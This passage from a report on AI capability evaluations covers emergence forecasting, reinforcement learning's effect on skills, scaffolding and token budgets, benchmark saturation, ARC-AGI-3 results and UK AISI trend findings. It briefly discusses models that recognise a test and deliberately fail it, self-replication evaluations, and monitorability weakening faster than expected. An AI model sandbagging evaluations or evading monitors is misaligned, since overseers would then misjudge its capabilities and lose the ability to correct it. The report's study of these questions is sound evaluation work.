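where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one response in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which a model most needs new ways of reasoning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct response in only 0.8% of groups of eight, so it may take a long time to start improving.

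### Forecasting a skill by fine-tuning weaker models

The forecasting methods in the previous section work only once scores have begun to rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast a skill from models that still scored no better than guessing.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. When the researchers only put a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-weight checkpoints scored at or very near the level of guessing on all four. The two larger models rose above it before the end of their training. Snell and colleagues described this pattern as a flat line that bends upwards:

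$$\text{score}(L) = B + A\,\max(E - L,\, 0)$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $B$ the score from guessing, $A$ the slope after the bend, and $E$ the loss at which the score begins to rise.

When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on a task, the bend appeared at a higher loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it further. They fitted the formula

$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

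where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. To forecast when a model would show the skill without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in the prompt. In a made-up case with $\alpha = 1$, suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.10 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.00 with 500. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the bend by 0.10, so the formula predicts that a model with five examples in its prompt will show the skill at a loss of 1.80.

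Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to the smallest model's checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could forecast the skill from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the skill required. The figure was 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly overstated, because another forecast, from models trained with somewhat more compute, narrowly missed.

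This fourfold range is short. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, though those smaller models could already solve some of the problems. If a developer's next model uses ten times as much compute as its current one, a method with a fourfold range could warn of a skill that appears at three times the current compute, but not one that appears at eight times. The method also forecasts only when the score will start to rise, not how high it will go.

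Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. The three open Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning the models, the researchers forecast that a version with about 325 billion weights would begin to solve APPS problems without fine-tuning, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because no such model was available.

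They don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change already under way in the model, or it might bring out a skill the model already has. They warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, as agents' tasks do. The method also requires a named task with at least a few hundred training examples, which evaluators may not have for a dangerous capability.

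### Whether reinforcement learning creates skills

If reinforcement learning only made a model better at things it could already do occasionally, evaluators could anticipate its results quite well by giving the starting model each problem many times and seeing which ones it ever solved. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

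Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, a starting model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, a model's single-attempt score on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its score with 256 attempts fell.

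Further training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model initially solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the others.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that the starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. They read the reasoning behind some rare successes to check that these weren't lucky guesses, and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, makes existing ways of reasoning more likely but doesn't add new ones. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) beat its starting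 model at every number of attempts.

Even if this is right, more reliable performance can amount to a new capability in practice, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model can't check its work, it will almost never finish a ten-step task when it gets each step right 2% of the time, but it will finish in about 11% of attempts when it gets each step right 80% of the time. A test that allows many attempts at each single step would miss this difference.

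Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied that Yue and colleagues had used problems that the starting models could already solve given enough attempts, so the models had little need to learn anything new. They taught a model with 8 billion weights 25 ways of transforming a string of letters, each with a meaningless name. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two transformations in a row, and tested the model on chains of transformations that it had not practised combining. Accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Practice on single transformations had almost no effect on accuracy on these longer chains.

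Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct responses, never got above 2.6% on chains of three, even with the same practice problems. A later experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests a reason. Rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a successful response, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the failed responses, so it makes a step less likely if that step appears more often in failures than in successes.

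Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings with simple rules, so they knew exactly what it had learned. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". Solving the harder problems with only these rules took too many steps to fit within the model's output limit. During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". This let it solve problems at the two hardest levels in 16 attempts, where the starting model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each.

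They then repeated the experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an open language model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that its training had never required.

However, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies. They taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning taught it to choose the right one for each puzzle, and its accuracy on longer puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. On chains of puzzles, reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning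 had included some two-part chains. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result.

One plausible explanation, from *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), is that reinforcement learning can build a combined skill if the model occasionally gets a complete solution right by chance. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits until they could do each one perfectly, then tested them on sequences that used both. Qu also gave some versions 100 worked examples of sequences before the reinforcement learning.

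| Model | Worked examples of sequences | Problems solved within 64 attempts, before | Success per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, an evaluator could not have told the first three models apart. Each could do both operations but failed all 150 test problems in 9,600 attempts. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

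Tests of the separate operations were misleading too, because a model that failed one could still learn to do the whole task. In another version of the experiment, the models saw one of the operations only inside worked sequences. They almost always failed when Qu asked for that operation alone, but they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution. With 300 worked sequences, reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%.

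*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained the model without any problems that used a certain pattern of calculation, but it still learned when to apply that pattern.

Part of the dispute is about whether a shortcut built from familiar rules counts as new. For evaluators, it matters more whether testing the starting model would have given warning. Sampling many attempts per problem often does, and developers would do well to try it before reinforcement learning begins. But it gave no warning for Qu's Gemma model or for the two hardest levels in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment. These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so they don't show how often such tests would miss new capabilities in frontier models, which also get far more reinforcement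 learning.

### Whether the gains follow a curve

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate during reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ the ceiling it approaches, $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half the gain. $B$ controls how steeply the rate rises. If a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, $B = 1$ and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 processor-hours, it reaches 40% after 1,000 processor-hours and 56% after 10,000.

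According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the study used over 400,000 processor-hours, and the curve let researchers predict large runs from the early part of a run. But a forecast can be made too early, since a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 2,100 hours stays within half a point of the curve above for the first 200 hours and reaches 86% after 10,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts of mathematics scores and average scores were very reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

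Gains from reinforcement learning can be fairly predictable on a known task. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection as the training problems. Their curve therefore predicts how much a model will improve on the kind of problem it is trained on, but not what else it will learn from that training, such as Qwen3-4B's extra shortcut.

### Gains without any training

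Some of the largest improvements in test scores come without training, when people give the same model a better prompt, tools, or software that lets it work in several steps (known as scaffolding). The weights don't change, so the model learns nothing that lasts beyond the session, but people can use more of the ability it already has.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than the area can hold. Project Naptime then gave GPT-4 Turbo new scaffolding, without changing the model itself, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. The first result was therefore well below what the model could already do.

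Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to compare such improvements with the effect of training larger models. This is the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement. Suppose scores on a test rise by 5 percentage points each time training compute doubles. A model scores 40%, and a new tool raises its score to 55%. Without the tool, the developer would have needed three doublings, so the compute-equivalent gain is $2^3 = 8$. If the developer quadruples training compute every year, the tool gives the same improvement as about 18 months of growth in training compute.

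This figure applies only to one model, tool and test. On another test where the same tool adds one point, the gain is $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15. Two tools with gains of 8 and 4 may together give much less than 32, since both may correct the same mistakes. Researchers can calculate the gain from fine-tuning in the same way, although fine-tuning does change the weights.

### Larger computing budgets

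An agent also needs computing power while it works. Evaluators usually limit this by capping the total number of tokens the agent can read and write per task. *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports what happened when the institute raised the cap.

About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on public software tests by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running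 code.

The limit also affected estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time.

| Budget per task | One recent model | Estimate for the current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

AISI found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Over the past year, the trend in the length of tasks models could complete was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

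Evaluators who keep the same token limit in a fixed suite to make scores comparable will underestimate new models by more than old ones, and so will think progress is slower than it is. AISI's remedy is to test each model at several token limits and report the whole curve. If the score is still rising at the largest limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What a failed test proves

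Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, go further. They argue that evaluations can never establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it.
2. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the way to bring it out.
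3. Nobody has a principled method for telling whether evaluators have got the best possible performance out of a model.
4. Later training, better scaffolding, new ways of using the model, or material that it reads while working could turn the failure into a success.
5. So a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The Naptime result supports the second and fourth steps, and AISI's results support them much more broadly. But Barnett and Thiergart chose Naptime because it was dramatic, and it doesn't show how often a model scores low despite high ability. On HealthBench, for example, a larger budget made no difference.

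The fourth step also combines two questions. Scaffolding brings out what a model can do with its present weights, while further training changes the weights. If a model fails a test and then passes after reinforcement learning, the first result may have been correct. Both questions matter when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train it further. If the weights stay on the developer's secure computers, only the developer can train the model further, and it can test the model again afterward.

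The argument holds for a bound with no conditions, because no finite set of failures can rule out every prompt, tool and method that people might invent. But evaluators can establish a bound for stated conditions. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at problems drawn at random from a set, its success rate on such problems, with the same tools and budget, is below 1% with 95% confidence. Abdulsalam and colleagues' starting model failed 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels, which puts its average success rate there below one in 10,000. That bound was sound for the starting model, but it stopped applying once they trained the model further.

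Evaluators can extend the test conditions by adding tools, raising the budget until scores level off, and fine-tuning the model on the task. If the model still fails, a user with fewer resources is unlikely to succeed soon. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of human misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous capabilities, although they think current evaluations fall well short. Such an assessment amounts to an upper bound on what a particular group of people can do with a particular model.

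Such a bound should come with a date, because people will find better ways to use the same model, and AISI notes that budgets that are too expensive today will become affordable as token prices fall. Even a bound that seems to follow from arithmetic can fail. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, applying the known rules one at a time could not solve the hard problems within the output limit, but the trained model found shorter solutions.

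Conditional bounds are much weaker if a model might be underperforming on purpose. Evaluators learn nothing about the limits of a model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it, however many attempts they make. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might overcome this where people can supply correct examples, such as known security flaws. Fine-tuning would not work for abilities that no human has, because nobody could write the examples.

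## Surveys of how quickly benchmarks stop being informative

When a model fails a test, evaluators have to ask whether they elicited its best performance. A test is saturated once all the leading models pass it, because it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) surveys 60 benchmarks to find out how common saturation is and which kinds of test are less prone to it.

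The researchers started with 61 reports that major developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks, and the researchers kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They then added benchmarks from widely cited papers and searched for others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. Every benchmark had to have public documentation, clear scoring rules, text-only questions and a reasonably current leaderboard (a public table of models' scores).

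The last requirement excluded BIG-Bench, one of the two examples DSIT had used in 2023. It may also have excluded other tests that people abandoned because they became too easy, so the survey could understate saturation among older tests.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from chance and those models score close to the highest achievable score. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. For example, a benchmark on which the top five models all score about 40% is stagnated, and a new training method may separate their scores again.

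To measure this, they compared the best model's score $s_1$ with the fifth-best model's score $s_5$, both written as fractions:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference, which estimates how much the difference could vary by chance alone, and $n$ is the number of questions. The index $S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation high when $S$ is 0.7 or above and very high when it is 0.9 or above.

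Akhtar and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where an ordinary standard error would divide by $n$, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. They did this because their tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny errors and very low indices.

| Questions | Best model | Fifth model | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
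| 400 | 95% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 80% | 50% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 93% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 5% | 3% | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The first test is saturated and the second is not. The third has the same scores as the first but more questions, which lowers the index. The fourth is far too hard for every model but still has an index of 0.90, because the formula measures only how close the scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stagnation is often difficult to tell from saturation in practice.

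The choice of $\sqrt{n}$ also matters a lot. With the ordinary standard error, the index of the first test would be 0.24 instead of 0.93. When the researchers recalculated all 60 indices that way, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in their original category (of five). Every index fell or stayed the same, so the number of saturated benchmarks could not have gone up. The survey is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

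### What the survey found

By the researchers' default measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also state that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Language models drafted that report and people checked it.

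The simple trend with age was not statistically significant, but age did matter in a joint model, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Both results can be true because another property can hide the effect of age. For example, if older tests also tended to have more questions, their size would lower the index while their age raised it. The survey compared tests of different ages at a single time and did not follow any one test, so it can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts.

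The number of questions was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. This result follows partly from how the index is defined, as the table shows, but using larger tests is still good advice because they can detect smaller differences.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping questions private protects a test from saturation, and they warn benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the survey could easily have missed a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

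The evidence on answer format is stronger because the two groups were of similar size and age. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed choices. Tests in several languages looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Tests that experts assembled did hold up better than others of a similar age. But one of the paper's examples, a series of visual puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, is already out of date. In the current results table from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, ten entries now share the top score of 98.5% on the first version, and the five best scores on the second version range from 93.8% to 95.8%.

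### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

A model came close to a perfect score on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, only a few months after its release. The test consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same levels. When ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

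Later scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

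OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But in September ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with OpenAI's and those in a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

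| Model | Month listed (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup compares models under identical conditions, including how well each one decides what to write down for later. The adapted setup comes closer to what a customer gets. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points higher in the adapted setup with the same weights, so the standard setup failed to bring out some of its ability. A safety evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should use the higher score.

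The adapted run scored higher even though it cost less. At maximum reasoning effort, it cost $17,332 and the standard run cost $26,098, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Extra tokens brought out more ability in AISI's experiments, but here the standard setup made the model spend tokens repeating its earlier reasoning.

Adding a fixed number of points cannot correct for the setup, because the gap between the standard and adapted setups was about 17 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The setup also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but lower on the adapted one.

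Mixing the columns also distorts the trend. The jump from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September combines a better model with a better setup. On the standard setup, the score rose by 55 points in eight weeks, and the change of setup accounts for the other 37. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the effect of the harness (the software around a model), since more than half of the rise came from the model.

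At the launch, Particle News reported that software from Duke University raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%. ARC Prize kept its official scores on the standard setup, but that setup didn't stay entirely fixed. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, an ARC Prize post from before GPT-5.6's release, links to a change in the default prompt that invited models to carry information forward. Some of the early improvement may be due to that change.

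ARC-AGI-3 is also a good test of the saturation index. ARC Prize ranks models on a hidden set of 55 games. Applying the index to it gives a rough result, because an efficiency score isn't quite the same as a share of correct answers.

| Date | Best score listed | Fifth-best score listed | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in March | under 1% | under 1% | at least 0.93 |
| 2 September | 99.95% | 2.11% | about 0 |
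| 17 November | 100% | 97.46% | 0.82 |

At launch the index would have been very high because no model could play the games. In September it would have been near zero, even though one model had an almost perfect score. The launch announcement for that model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described it as saturating the test. The word is often used this way, but a test on which one model leads all its rivals by 65 points still clearly shows which model is ahead. It just can't measure further improvement in the leader. By mid-November five models had scores above 97% on the adapted setup, so the test no longer clearly separated the top models either. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Samuel Albanie as writing that "arc-agi-3 is dead", but on the standard setup the test still distinguished the leading models quite well.

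### Why the top scores converge

A leaderboard can show that scores have converged but not why. The explanation developers would most welcome is that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news if a test is valid and models can do what it measures. ARC Prize largely interprets GPT-6 Astra's result this way. On the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence.

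A model can get the same high scores by memorising test questions and answers that leaked into its training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to half of all the questions. It gets all of that half right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 80%. On new questions of the same kind, it would score 60%. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize reports the best scores only on question sets that it does not publish, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

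Even when a benchmark's questions are hidden, a developer can train a model on many problems of the same type. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of this with the earlier ARC puzzles, which are coloured grids that models receive as numbers. Some models used the right colour for each number without being told the code, so they had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles.

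The ARC-AGI-3 agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, is a more open example. It runs an open-weight model offline on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. None of its weights were trained on the test games, but one of the selected entries used weights from reinforcement learning, and the system records the agent's own runs for this kind of training. Skill gained this way is real and would carry over to new games in the same format, but a new set of similar games can't show whether it carries over to other tasks.

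Errors in a test can also keep scores from rising even when models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers and overlap with training data. They cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems from the forecasting study described earlier. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored about 80% at the end of 2025, and these faults may partly explain why their scores were so close.

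A test may have too few questions to detect a real difference between models. If one model truly solves 95% of a kind of problem and another 93%, the ordinary standard error of the difference on 400 questions is about 1.7 points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. With about 1,100 questions, the same gap would just exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Evaluators can solve this problem by writing more questions, without waiting for better models.

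Of these causes, only mastery might involve a capability that nobody predicted, and often it doesn't. Leaked answers, faulty checks and small tests can all make scores converge when no model has learned anything new. Training aimed at a test does add skill, but a developer who does it on purpose is unlikely to be surprised by the result. The number of saturated benchmarks therefore doesn't show how many predictions failed, and the 29 in the survey are only weak evidence for DSIT's claim.

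### How much warning evaluators get

Saturation usually shows in a benchmark's scores before it is complete. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1.5% in early summer, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. By then, anyone following the scores could see that the test might not stay informative for long.

They had little time to act on it, because GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score came less than six weeks later. ARC Prize was already publishing lessons from a preview of the games in August 2025, seven months before the launch, and the finished test lasted just over five months on the adapted setup. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, at least four months after GPT-6 Astra's result. Predicting saturation helps only if evaluators start building the next test well before the current one looks easy, perhaps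 on the day they release it.

ARC Prize's one prediction about the capability itself was wrong. Before the launch, it expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. Instead, once a frontier model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. As with the FrontierMath forecasts, the mistake was about how strong a known skill would be. The test revealed this mistake because it counted actions as well as completed games.

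Like the forecasting record, Akhtar and colleagues' 60 leaderboards cover only tasks that somebody had thought to test. No leaderboard can therefore show whether people were wrong about which capability would appear.

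## Reports from evaluators whose tests were overtaken

Organisations that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities know more about an outdated test than a leaderboard can show. They chose which capability to look for, and they often record when the test stopped being useful and what they tried next.

Evaluators' accounts also help to show whether a test was overtaken because they failed to predict the model's progress or because they failed to update the test. A model may gain a skill that nobody had considered, or gain a familiar skill sooner than people expected. Either would support DSIT's claim. But evaluators may also have expected the skill at about that time and kept using the old test anyway.

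### The UK institute's first two years of tests

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together results from more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), dated 18 December, calls the report the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are changing.

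| Test | Earlier score | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions (experts: 38%) | about 23% (2022) | about 61% |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments (experts: 44%) | below experts (before mid-2024) | about 84% |

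The self-replication tasks cover steps an AI system would have to take to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing time. The percentages for biology and laboratory advice follow from AISI's figures for how far models fell short of experts or beat them.

Models could still score much higher on most of these tests, but comparing them with experts on the biology tests no longer distinguishes new models from one another. A model first beat biology PhDs on AISI's questions at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested gave better laboratory advice than experts did.

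In some of AISI's other tests, which were closer to real laboratory work, models had to write full instructions for an experiment, and the institute checked a selection in a laboratory. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. Another test added photographs to the questions about failed experiments. Models beat experts on that version in mid-2025, about a year after they had done so on text alone. In a study of people with no scientific training, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions as those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%).

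The institute sorted its hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty, so it already had harder tasks when models improved on the easier ones. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI's simulated computer networks were harder still. In one of them an attacker has to pass nine stages, and of the first three, models were making progress only on the easiest. By 2026 some models could finish a simulated network attack if they had a large enough token budget.

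AISI had a test for each of these skills, so the kinds of skill that appeared were not a surprise. It is harder to tell whether they came early. The institute calls the pace extraordinary, but it also says the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not a forecast, and it gives no earlier predictions to compare with the scores.

The scores are probably too low. AISI often could not fine-tune the models and did not give them as much computing power as they could use. When its staff spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools for one model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The measured rate of progress may also be too low. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later, updated version but plotted the result at the original release date, which makes those early models look more capable than they were at release.

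The institute misjudged timing more clearly in its work on monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In May 2026, AISI described how it expected monitorability to get worse. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed of at least some of the changes.

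### Hacking tests that ran out

Public hacking benchmarks became too easy sooner than AISI's private tasks did. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public benchmark of this kind within four weeks. By late 2025 the firm's co-founder, David Slater, had called the benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells simulated attacks to its customers, so it gains if people distrust public tests. But Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. *Overview*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved 100% of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and scored 0.83 out of 1 on CyberGym, which uses flaws from real software.

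When AISI was reporting 50% on apprentice-level tasks, Armadin's team had already given up on the public benchmarks that month. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tasks and agent software. A test can stop being useful long before models have mastered the field it is meant to cover.

Many people kept using the outdated tests. Epoch AI found that several of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. These benchmarks made the models look similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break into a system. If Slater's team could see by late 2025 that these tests were no longer useful, the misleading comparisons of 2026 happened mainly because people failed to replace them.

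Further training also contributed to the confusion. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was much stronger. The early results were correct for that checkpoint, but people applied them to the later version, which had the same name. Rerunning the tests on the April version, as AISI did, would have prevented this mistake without anyone having to foresee a new capability.

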